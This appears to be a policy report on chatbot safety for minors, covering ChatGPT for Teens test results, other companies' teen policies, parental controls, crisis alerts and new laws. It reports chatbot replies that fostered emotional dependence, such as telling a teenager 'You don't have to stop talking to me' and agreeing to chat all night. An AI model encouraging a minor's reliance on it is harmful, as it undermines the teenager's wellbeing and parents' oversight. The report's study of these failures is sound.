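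OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that it should also avoid terms of endearment. ChatGPT for Teens also has break reminders and a study mode that guides pupils through a problem before giving the answer. Parents who link their accounts get further controls.

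One feature seems to work against these safeguards. Teenagers can choose a "friendly" style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI says that personalisation need not blur the line between a tool and a human relationship. That may be true of options such as accent colours, but warmth increased adults' attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

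OpenAI published its first test scores for under-18s in August. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% on self-harm, 97.1% on sexual content, 92.1% on emotional reliance and 80.8% on eating disorders. Emotional reliance was the only one of six areas in which it scored lower than the model it replaced, which had scored 93.7%, but OpenAI found none of the differences between the models statistically significant. Because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations for the tests, the scores do not measure how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use.

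### Independent tests of the teen version

The Youth AI Safety Institute had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts for five weeks when OpenAI launched the new version, so it repeated the tests afterwards. It used more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a referral to outside help. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

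| The reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Recommended a specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The Institute's main finding is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. This is accurate but somewhat harsh, because a reply that told a 13-year-old to go to her mother counted as a miss if it named no medical resource. The overall referral rate fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of only about six prompts. The changes within particular topics are more worrying. Hotline referrals fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm and from 63% to 3% for depression, though they rose from 4% to 58% for drug and alcohol use.

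ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Before it, nearly every reply to these prompts contained a question, usually to check whether the user was in danger, but afterwards only 13% did. When a tester asked how to bandage a deep cut without telling her mother, for example, the chatbot did not ask whether she was safe. If OpenAI was trying to make the chatbot less engaging, it removed useful questions while leaving in the offers to keep talking that still ended many replies.

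The new rules about friendship made little visible difference. Testers sent 168 prompts about relationships and development from accounts for 13- and 17-year-olds, and most replies were much the same before and after the launch. When a tester said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It named deep blue as its favourite colour and agreed to talk all night, though it mentioned that sleep is important. It refused every sexual or romantic roleplay that testers explicitly requested. The testers found no difference between how it treated 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

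A tester using the teen version of ChatGPT posed as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. ChatGPT interrupted the conversation to show two replies and have the tester pick the better one. OpenAI has trained models on such choices, so a child's answer during a breakdown could influence how the chatbot talks to other users. The Institute also found that OpenAI generally uses teenagers' ChatGPT conversations for training by default, as it does adults'.

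The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that its comparison cannot show that the teen version caused the changes, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same period. OpenAI did replace ChatGPT's default model on 6 August, during the first round of tests. The Institute did not measure how often its scorers agreed with one another. It receives money from technology companies, including some whose products it tests, but says in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it has complete editorial independence.

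OpenAI told Fried that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice, and that its own larger-scale data showed hotline information appearing more often for under-18s over the same period. The Institute's results and OpenAI's data could both be right, since ChatGPT might show hotlines to more teenagers overall while omitting them from replies to the Institute's prompts. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the share of relevant conversations in which hotlines appear.

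The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, which is worse than the "high risk" rating Common Sense Media gave it in October 2025. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written for the Institute, calls on OpenAI to admit only adults until it can show that the protections work.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Snap

Google began opening Gemini to children under 13 in 2025, through accounts that parents manage with its Family Link service. Google knows these children's ages from the birth dates their parents provided, but only in families that use Family Link. Axios reports that Google also turned on Gemini within its Classroom service for American schools in August 2026.

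Common Sense Media rates both the under-13 and teenage versions of Gemini "high risk" on its ratings page, *Youth AI Safety Institute*. When it published these ratings in September 2025, it said that both versions seemed to be the adult product with safety features added. Google replied that it had specific safeguards for under-18s and had added more after finding that some replies were not working as intended. A parent's permission to use a chatbot does not make its replies suitable for a nine-year-old.

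In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version of them with parental controls. The suspension covered users who had given a teenager's birth date and those Meta suspected were minors based on its own age prediction. Teenagers could still use Meta's AI assistant. This division is sensible because it removes the part of the product most likely to encourage attachment and leaves the part that helps with homework. However, teenagers can also confide in the assistant, which Common Sense Media rates an "unacceptable risk".

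xAI's terms let 13- to 17-year-olds use Grok with a parent's permission. Common Sense Media published a report in January 2026 that found Grok unsafe for teenagers, and also rates it an "unacceptable risk". Grok's later improvement on the EUDAIMONIA benchmark does not answer this criticism, because that test did not cover minors.

Snap makes My AI available to Snapchat users aged 13 and over. The company says the chatbot takes into account the birth date a user has given, so this protection depends on that date being accurate.

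These ratings do not reliably rank the products, because Common Sense Media tested them at different times and bases the overall rating on how severe and how likely each harm is, so one serious failure can outweigh many good replies. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Common Sense Media, November 2025) provides a fairer comparison because it examined ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI together, using teenagers' accounts where the companies offered them. It rated the use of chatbots for mental health support unacceptable overall. All four had improved in responding to explicit mentions of suicide, but Common Sense Media reported systematic failures on conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis.

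### Anthropic's adults-only rule

Anthropic requires users of Claude to confirm that they are at least 18. In December 2025 it said that software flags conversations in which users identify themselves as minors, and that it disables an account once a review confirms that the user is a minor. It was also developing a way to detect less obvious signs that a user is underage.

Anthropic and OpenAI treat a stated age differently. A girl who tells Claude she is 15 may lose her account, while one who tells ChatGPT may see no change. Anthropic's rule relies on stronger evidence than a typed birth date, but it gives teenagers a reason to hide their age. A girl who has learned to hide hers by not mentioning school will also get advice written for an adult. The rule could cut off a minor who is describing a crisis, so what Claude says before the account closes matters.

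Common Sense Media rates Claude a "moderate risk", the best rating among the general-purpose chatbots discussed here, but Claude is also the only one that officially has no minors among its users. Some teenagers use it anyway, and Anthropic has no teen version, so those it fails to detect get the full adult product.

### Character.AI and the effects of exclusion

Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Axios that teenagers without a safe version of a chatbot are "going to go to a less safe model experience". This is the main argument against excluding minors, and Character.AI's decision to exclude them is the best opportunity to test it.

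In December 2024, after lawsuits over harm to young users, Character.AI introduced a separate model for under-18s with filters for violence and sex. It also began notifying users after an hour of continuous use. Some users complained that the characters had lost their personality. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would stop offering minors open-ended chat.

The company phased the change in over four weeks. It first limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit until chat ended on 25 November. Minors could still read their old conversations and make videos and images with characters, and the company soon added interactive stories with a more fixed structure. A gradual end was probably kinder than a sudden one, since some teenagers on Reddit had described distress when a character merely changed.

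Character.AI combined its own age-estimation model with outside checks, including Persona's, to identify minors. These checks can easily miss a child who uses an adult's account. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said in November 2025 that his six-year-old daughter used the app on his account, under his supervision.

Little is known about where the excluded teenagers went. Some may have moved to other companion apps with weaker protections, as Jonas's argument implies. Others may have turned to ChatGPT, claimed to be adults or stopped. Pew's survey found that 9% of American teenagers used Character.AI just before the exclusion. Repeating that question now would show how many still say they use it, and asking about other companion apps would show whether use had risen elsewhere. Even a large move to other apps would not prove that exclusion had failed, since some of the teenagers who stopped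 might be better off.

The results would also apply only partly to general-purpose chatbots. A teenager who loses access to ChatGPT loses help with schoolwork as well as a chatbot to talk to, and so has more reason to find a replacement or lie about their age than one who loses access to Character.AI's characters.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs, possible liability from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. The company had said minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so losing them is unlikely to have been the main cause.

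Character.AI's bankruptcy meant that a buyer might acquire years of users' intimate conversations. Disney agreed to buy some of the company's assets for $20 million, and 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in November. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would continue and users' data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

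That exception protects only the minors whom Character.AI has identified. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 21 and escaped detection counts as an adult, so her conversations would go to the buyer. Leaving identified minors' data out of the sale also does not delete it, and many of those teenagers have not been able to chat on the app for a year.

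## Parental controls, time limits and break reminders

Most of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens apply whether or not a parent is involved. Parental controls are separate and start only when a parent and a teenager link their accounts, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

### Linking accounts

Either a parent or a teenager can ask to link their ChatGPT accounts by sending an invitation by email or phone number, which the other has to accept. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent at a time. Either can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI tells the parent, who can no longer change settings or receive alerts. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported in September 2025 that users under 18 needed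 a parent's permission, but a teenager can use ChatGPT without linking an account.

Google gives parents of younger children much more power. A child under 13 with a supervised account cannot use Gemini until a parent turns it on in Family Link. Google emails the parent when the child first uses it, and the parent can turn it off again at any time. Google also asks for the parent's sign-in or an access code before it will stop supervision. (Supervised accounts cannot use Gemini at all in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.)

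It makes sense to let a sixteen-year-old, but not a nine-year-old, end a parent's supervision, because a sixteen-year-old who could never leave it might open another account. But supervision that teenagers can end gives the least protection to those who most want to hide what they are doing.

### What parents can change

A linked parent can change eleven settings in ChatGPT. The content filter is on by default. Persistent memory, voice, image generation and the use of the teenager's conversations to train OpenAI's models are also on by default, and the parent can turn each of them off. The parent has to schedule quiet hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and turn on the setting that starts new chats in study mode. A parent who links an account but never changes the settings will therefore receive alerts, but the teenager can still talk to ChatGPT aloud at any hour.

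Turning off voice seems more likely to reduce use than turning off memory. Adults in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent longer with ChatGPT when they spoke to it, while access to earlier conversations made little difference to attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. None of the eleven settings covers flattery, emotional warmth or questions at the end of replies. ITIF suggests that companies could let parents restrict sycophantic language, which would extend the controls to some of the behaviour that critics worry about.

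The table compares the main controls. The entries for ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI come from the companies' own help pages and announcements up to November 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini for under-13s | Meta AI | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a parent turn the chatbot off? | Only for scheduled hours | Yes | No, but parents can limit the social media app that contains it | Company ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 |
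| What does the parent see? | Settings and alerts | Email at first use | Up to ten topics from the past week, and alerts | Weekly summary of use, as launched in March 2025 |
| Are there crisis alerts? | Yes | None listed | Yes | None at launch |

ChatGPT's quiet hours let parents block use at particular times, such as 10 pm to 7 am, but not set a daily limit. Meta does offer a daily limit. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, wrote that parents could limit a teenager's time on an app to as little as 15 minutes a day, including time spent talking to AI. Because the limit covers the whole app, a parent who uses it to reduce a teenager's time with Instagram's chatbot also reduces the time the teenager can spend with friends there. They also wrote that the AI assistant would remain available even if parents turned off the AI characters.

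Character.AI's version was more of a report than a set of controls. Once a teenager entered a parent's email address, the parent received a weekly summary of how long the teenager had spent on the app and with which characters. The summary did not include the messages.

### How a crisis alert reaches a parent

Suppose that a 15-year-old girl with a linked account tells ChatGPT late one evening that she wants to hurt herself.

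1. Software detects possible signs of self-harm in the conversation.
2. A small team of specially trained people reviews the case.
3. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts her mother by email, text message and a notification on her phone, unless she has opted out.
4. The message briefly describes the type of concern and may suggest sources of support. It does not include the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not provide a transcript if the mother asks for one.

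OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) described the first three steps at the system's launch. OpenAI has since added alerts about disordered eating and about accounts it permanently closes over violence-related conversations. It is gradually introducing alerts for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over a serious concern about harm to others. The eating-disorder alerts cover only the ordinary chat mode, and voice conversations cannot trigger the newest alerts about violence.

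Meta began sending similar alerts in July 2026 to parents who supervise a teenager on Instagram in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) says that the company's software looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and that a person reviews every flagged chat. If the teenager's meaning is unclear, Meta alerts the parent anyway.

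Human review is important because serious danger is rare. In an invented example, 200 of 100,000 linked teenagers are in serious danger in a given month. The software flags 180 of them and 1% of the others, or 998 teenagers, so only about 15% of the flags are correct. If reviewers dismiss nine in ten of the false flags and none of the real ones, they send 180 justified alerts and about 100 false ones. A policy of sending an alert when in doubt, like Meta's, would miss fewer teenagers in danger but cause more false alarms.

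OpenAI also accepts that it will raise some false alarms, which it considers better than staying silent. This is reasonable for a single alert, since a needless conversation is much less serious than a missed crisis. But a parent who has received three false alarms may pay less attention to the next alert. Neither company's announcement gives a rate for false alarms or missed cases.

The review also takes time. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported at the launch that alerts would probably arrive hours after the system flagged a conversation. When Geoffrey Fowler tested the system for The Washington Post in October 2025, the alert took about 24 hours. OpenAI may have sped up the process since, but it still warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring. A next-day alert could help a teenager who has been in despair for weeks,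 but ChatGPT's immediate reply matters far more for one who is about to self-harm. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that those replies often left out a crisis hotline.

At the launch, OpenAI was still working out when to contact emergency services if it could not reach a parent. Meta was building a way to alert emergency services about conversations with Meta AI, as it already does about posts on Facebook and Instagram. It made over 19,000 such referrals in 2025.

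### Teenagers' privacy and unsafe parents

Parents using ChatGPT's controls cannot read their child's conversations. Meta shows parents slightly more. Since April 2026, supervising parents have been able to see the topics their teenager raised with Meta AI over the past seven days, even when the chatbot declined to answer (Meta, *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, 2026). In October, Meta extended this to its separate Meta AI app (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). Teenagers can see the same list.

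The topics Meta shows parents are very broad. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a question about how to comfort a friend whose brothers ignore him would appear as "Relationships". That topic also covers couples, family trouble and self-identity, and Meta shows the parent all of these sub-topics whichever one the teenager asked about. A question listed under "Health and Well-being" could be about a sprained ankle or drug use.

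The vagueness of these topics protects a boy who has asked whether he is gay, but it gives his parents little useful information if he is in trouble. It could also mislead them, because a father may see "substance use and recovery" on the list when his son asked about stretching before football. Meta suggests that parents look at the topics with their teenager, which would clear up such misunderstandings.

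Showing parents whole conversations would tell them more, but it would probably stop many teenagers from asking sensitive questions. ITIF criticises a US Senate bill that would require the collection of children's conversation logs, pointing out that some parents do not have their children's best interests in mind and that older teenagers need room to work out who they are. ChatGPT's alerts already reduce teenagers' privacy, since strangers at OpenAI may read a message that a girl would not show her own mother.

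An alert can be dangerous when the parent is causing the distress. If a girl tells ChatGPT that she wants to die because her father hits her, and her account is linked to his, he learns from the alert that she has been talking. He doesn't see her words, but he may guess that she also mentioned the hitting. Neither OpenAI nor Meta describes an exception for such cases, though a reviewer who reads the conversation could notice the danger.

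A teenager has some protection because she can choose which parent to link to. She can also unlink, but OpenAI will tell the linked parent. Adults have a better option, Trusted Contact, which lets them choose anyone to receive an alert about suicide. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and send the alert to that person when a reviewer has reason to think the teenager's home is unsafe. Most parents of a suicidal child would want to know and would try to help, so the risk that some homes are unsafe justifies making exceptions to parental alerts but not abandoning them.

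### How many families use the controls

No chatbot company appears to have published the share of its teenage users whose parents have linked an account. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions "encouraging engagement from families" five months after the parental controls launched but gives no number. Meta says the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but it doesn't give the starting figure, so the share could have risen from 2% to 5% or from 30% to 65%.

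The available figures on the use of parental controls come from social media, and they are low. In January 2024, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate hearing that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their Snapchat accounts to a parent's. That was roughly 2% of Snapchat's approximately 20 million teenage users in the United States. The Washington Post reported the same month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision by the end of 2022. Few of the parents who used it had changed any settings.

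News of teenagers' deaths has frightened many parents and could increase their use of chatbot controls. However, Pew's survey suggested that some parents do not know their teenager uses a chatbot, which could reduce adoption.

Even with good adoption figures, comparing families that use the controls with families that don't would not easily show whether the controls help. In a 2018 survey of 215 parents and their teenagers, Ghosh and colleagues found that parents were more likely to use monitoring apps if the teenager had been a victim of online abuse or had problems with peers. The apps may have done harm, but it is at least as likely that parents installed them after something had gone wrong. A company could get a clearer answer by inviting a random selection of families to link accounts and comparing their teenagers with those of families it had not yet invited.

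### How children get round them

Fowler got around ChatGPT's parental controls in about five minutes by logging out of the teenager's account and making a new one on the same computer. The controls apply only to the linked account, so they have no effect on a second account, on ChatGPT used without logging in, or on a friend's phone. Jacqueline Nesi, a psychologist at Brown University, says in *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2025) that the controls work only if the child has their own account.

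Age prediction, which OpenAI introduced after Fowler's test, solves part of the problem. If it classifies the owner of the second account as a minor, that account gets the teen version. But it does not identify the child's parents, so the quiet hours and alerts do not carry over to that account. A prediction can also take up to two weeks, and by then the child may have opened another account.

A child can also switch to another chatbot. Aura, a company that sells online safety software, found children using 88 different AI platforms, according to its chief medical officer in Chatterjee's report. Parents are unlikely to set up controls on every one. A block on the phone or the home internet connection can cover many of them at once, and leaving the phone in the kitchen overnight covers all of them unless the child can use another device, such as a laptop.

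A control that a determined teenager can evade may still help others. A boy who wants to ask ChatGPT one question at midnight and finds it blocked may go to sleep, because opening another account takes effort and means admitting to himself that he is breaking a rule. This is less plausible for a boy who is dependent on the chatbot, because he has a stronger reason to make the effort.

### Time limits and break reminders

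A time limit stops the conversation, whereas a break reminder only suggests stopping. By default, Meta reminds teenagers to close Facebook after an hour a day, and a supervising parent can set a limit after which the app no longer opens. ChatGPT has break reminders and quiet hours, and OpenAI announced in July 2026 that teenagers who use it for long periods would see the reminders more often.

There is no known published trial of break reminders or session limits in a chatbot, so the evidence must come from other products. The most discouraging figure concerns TikTok, which in 2023 gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day that they could extend by entering a passcode. With the limit, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%, according to internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky and reported by American public radio in 2024. TikTok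 said the lawsuit quoted its documents misleadingly.

Limits seem to work better for people who want them. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave a random selection of about 2,000 American adults an app that let them set their own daily limits on their phones. They spent 22 minutes (16%) less a day on social media and other tempting apps than participants without it. A teenager who keeps promising herself to log off at eleven might welcome the same help. ChatGPT could offer it to her directly, but at present only a parent can set quiet hours on a linked account.

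China has imposed compulsory limits on a far larger scale, restricting minors from November 2019 to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays. Zendle and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, analysed about seven billion hours of play from more than two billion accounts, using data from the software company Unity. They compared how common heavy play was before and after the rule, counting an account as heavy in any week when it was used to play for at least four hours a day on six days.

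Heavy play did not fall after the rule took effect. An account was 1.14 times as likely to be played heavily in any given week as before. The researchers did not interpret this as a real increase because they had decided in advance to treat only a doubling or more as meaningful.

The data did not include players' ages, which limits what we can conclude about minors. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players and the rule halved their heavy play, the total would fall by only 10%, and a rise among adults could hide that. The study also covers only games that sent data to Unity, and it cannot distinguish companies that ignored the rule from children who got round it with an adult's account. It does not cover the stricter 2021 rule, which allowed minors only an hour on Fridays, at weekends and on public holidays. The study is still good evidence that a national limit can fail to produce a visible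 change, even in a country that requires players to register under their real names.

This precedent applies only partly to chatbots. A child who reaches the limit on one game or chatbot can switch to another. But gaming is mostly leisure, while a pupil may need a chatbot for schoolwork. If she spent the afternoon revising with it, a strict limit could cut her off from homework help that evening. ITIF opposes time limits set by law partly because children can evade them with extra accounts, and argues that parents should decide instead.

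Break reminders usually appear after a long session, so they would usually miss someone who opens ChatGPT thirty times a day for five minutes at a time. In the study by Milton and colleagues, people who felt dependent used chatbots more often than others, but their sessions were not clearly longer. The chatbot's next reply may also work against the reminder, for example by offering to keep talking. OpenAI could test whether its reminders have any effect by withholding them from a random group of teenagers and comparing how soon teenagers with and without reminders stop chatting.

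The case for time limits is strongest at night. Jason Nagata, the paediatrician who led the 2026 review of chatbots and adolescent mental health, told Chatterjee that children who chat all night lose sleep, and recommended limiting night-time use. A block from 11 pm to 6 am would rarely interfere with homework. But a child in distress is least likely to find anyone awake during those hours, so a blocked chatbot should still show how to reach a crisis line.

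### Settings that only a parent can switch off

If few parents turn a protection on, a company can turn it on for everyone and let parents turn it off. Defaults can have large effects. Madrian and Shea (2001) found that when an American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, participation rose from 49% to 86%, even though anyone could opt out. Meta reported in 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the default restrictions on Instagram, which they need a parent's permission to loosen. That is far higher than the supervision figure of under 10%, though some of those teenagers may have wanted looser settings and not dared to ask.

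Fortune (2026) reports that critics had faulted Meta for safety features that users had to turn on themselves. Under its August 2026 settlement with American states, Meta will by default limit teenagers to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook and block their access from midnight to 6 am. According to the California Attorney General, only a parent can lift these restrictions. Meta will count a teenager's time on both apps together, including time on multiple accounts if it detects that they belong to the same person.

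PPC Land (2026) reports that the settlement gives Meta six months to make the changes, so there are no results yet. The limits apply to social media, but they will be the first large test of a default that only a parent can lift. The test could offer considerable lessons for chatbots if Meta publishes how much teenagers' use falls and how many parents lift the limit.

ChatGPT currently combines the two approaches. The content filter is on by default and only a parent can turn it off, while quiet hours apply only if a parent has linked an account and scheduled them. OpenAI could instead close ChatGPT overnight to all identified minors unless a linked parent objects. It could also turn off training on their conversations by default, without any loss to the teenagers.

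Defaults that only a parent can change depend on the company knowing the user's age, and on the person who changes them really being a parent. They are also harder on teenagers whose parents are absent, hostile or unable to read the instructions, because these teenagers have nobody to lift a limit that does not suit them. The harm is small if the limit is a block on chatting at 2 am, and much larger if it is a two-hour cap on a product the teenager uses for schoolwork, so the late-night block is a better candidate for this kind of default.

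## What laws require of chatbots used by minors

Companies can withdraw protections they introduced voluntarily, but legislators have begun to make some protections compulsory. Most of these measures set defaults that only a parent can change, forbid certain chatbot behaviour unless the user is an adult, keep minors out, or require notices and reminders.

| Measure | What it mainly does | Status in early December 2026 |
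|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Notices, break reminders and suicide protocols | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Defaults that only a parent can change | Signed in September 2026, with most duties starting in July 2027 |
| New York's S9051B | Bars twelve kinds of feature unless the user is an adult | Text sets a starting date of 1 January 2027 |
| Federal CHATBOT Act | Parental consent and family accounts | Through a Senate committee |
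| Federal GUARD Act | Keeps minors out of AI companions | Through a Senate committee |
| Federal SAFE BOTs Act | Notices and break reminders | Through the House, as part of the KIDS Act |

### Which chatbots the laws cover

California's law on companion chatbots may cover ChatGPT because it defines them by what they can do, regardless of how their makers market them. Under the law, a companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. The definition excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT doesn't sustain relationships, but that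 would be hard to defend because ChatGPT remembers a user's earlier conversations.

New York's definition is broader. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), the text of S9051B, covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation in ordinary language, so it includes ChatGPT and Gemini. A research or customer-service tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics.

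The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) defines an "AI companion" by its behavior. A chatbot counts as one under the bill if it simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction and also presents itself as a character or social being with a lasting identity, shows persistent affection, or engages in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". A general-purpose chatbot arguably does the last of these whenever it responds sympathetically to a teenager describing a break-up, so whether ChatGPT is an AI companion could depend on how warmly it replies.

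The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), as introduced, covers websites and apps whose primary function is to provide a chatbot. That includes ChatGPT but probably not My AI, which is a small part of Snapchat. The bill excludes purely educational products.

McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to shape state laws to exempt some of their key products. If general-purpose assistants were exempt, the laws would not cover the chatbots that most teenagers use.

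### California's protective defaults

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine. It passed the two chambers by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. From July 2027, a company that lets under-18s use a companion chatbot has to do the following by default:

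- turn off persistent memory;
- turn off push notifications;
- limit a continuous session to one hour;
- limit total chatting to two hours a day across all its companion chatbots.

Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay fixed if no parent has linked an account. ChatGPT currently has the opposite defaults for teenagers, with memory on and no quiet hours unless a parent changes them. Parents will also be able to block all access for a child under 16.

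The time limits apply to the whole product, so two hours of chemistry revision would use up the day's allowance. The evidence that such limits reduce heavy use is weak. The law does not require a night-time block.

The memory rule makes sensible exceptions for information that a chatbot needs to keep the child safe or to apply the user's preferences, including educational settings. Users aged 16 and 17 may also reopen a saved conversation, provided the company does not use it to build a lasting profile. This exception seems to imply that a 15-year-old cannot continue yesterday's chat unless a parent turns memory on.

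The law also lists fourteen things that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from doing to a child. Several match behaviour that researchers have measured. The chatbot should not:

- claim to be conscious, human or capable of emotion;
- express or simulate romantic interest;
- claim to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- discourage breaks, or suggest that the child needs to return often;
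- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- give excessive praise that is out of proportion to the context.

A plea not to leave, like those De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, would count as discouraging a break. Teasers and closing questions are not on the list, although they are probably much more common than pleas in general-purpose chatbots.

The law also does not forbid a company to train a chatbot on engagement or to choose versions by how many users return. It may limit these practices indirectly, because a company can use a child's personal information only for a few purposes, such as providing or maintaining the service the child requested. Training the next model on a 15-year-old's conversations arguably goes beyond those purposes. A company might reply that training is part of maintaining the service, and a court or regulator would have to decide.

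### Determining age or protecting everyone

Many state chatbot laws protect minors only once a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, which gives companies an incentive not to find out. California instead lets companies either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everybody.

A company that chooses to apply the protections for minors to everyone has to keep the default settings locked until it actually knows that a user is an adult. Until then, adults would have no chatbot memory and a limit of two hours a day. A small homework service might accept those restrictions, but OpenAI could hardly impose them on every Californian who uses ChatGPT for work.

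Companies will mostly determine the age of app users by requesting the age signal that California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires phones and app stores to provide. Most websites don't receive that signal. For users of those sites, Eichen and Leong explain, the company has to meet the standard in the state's 2024 social media law and have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The attorney general proposed detailed rules in May 2026 and was due to finish them by the end of the year. Under the draft, companies could use facial estimates, identity documents and cryptographic proofs, but not a typed birth date. A minor who opens ChatGPT on a library computer should therefore no longer get the adult version just by claiming to be 19.

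Colorado's 2026 chatbot law goes further in one respect. It requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong, so a company cannot avoid the duty by arguing that its chatbot is not a companion. Draft regulations from August suggest that largely the same methods will satisfy both states.

A company can avoid most of the duties in California's law by excluding minors. It then only has to check ages and publish how it does so. Anthropic, which already admits only adults, would have much less to do than OpenAI. The lighter duties give companies a financial reason to exclude teenagers, even though the law is meant to make chatbots safe for them.

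### Audits, alerts and penalties

Companies that admit minors must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. An independent auditor must check compliance by January 2029 and every two years afterwards. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, and this exemption probably covers most companion apps.

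The audits will mainly check whether a company has suitable policies, follows them and tests whether its safeguards work. They don't have to measure whether teenagers sleep better or find it easier to stop chatting. The public will see only a summary, though the attorney general can obtain the full report for cause.

If a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It may alert the parent only if doing so does not risk serious harm to the child, as it might if the parent is abusive. Once a company knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent "if practicable", with no similar exception for cases where this could endanger the child.

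Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm from certain violations, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

Adam's Law also appears to leave a six-month gap. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, it removes SB 243's protections for users known to be minors, including break reminders and measures against sexually explicit content. The replacements do not start until 1 July. Until then, California's chatbot statutes may protect minors less than they do now, although the duty to have a suicide protocol continues.

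### The CHATBOT Act and China's draft rules

The CHATBOT Act, a bill before Congress, would require chatbot companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before anyone aged 13 to 17 opens an account. Children under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account. Companies would have to close existing accounts that they know belong to minors and that don't meet these requirements.

Parents with a family account could limit their child's time on the chatbot, turn off notifications and rewards, and decide how long the chatbot remembers what the child writes. They could also read every conversation. Each control would start at its most protective setting, which for a time limit could mean the shortest one the company offers.

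The CHATBOT Act, as introduced, expressly does not require companies to verify users' ages or collect age data they don't already collect. It applies when a company knows that a user is a minor, or when a reasonable person in its position would have known. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that adults would have to surrender identifying information to prove their age. The bill doesn't require this, but some companies might check everyone's age to reduce their legal risk.

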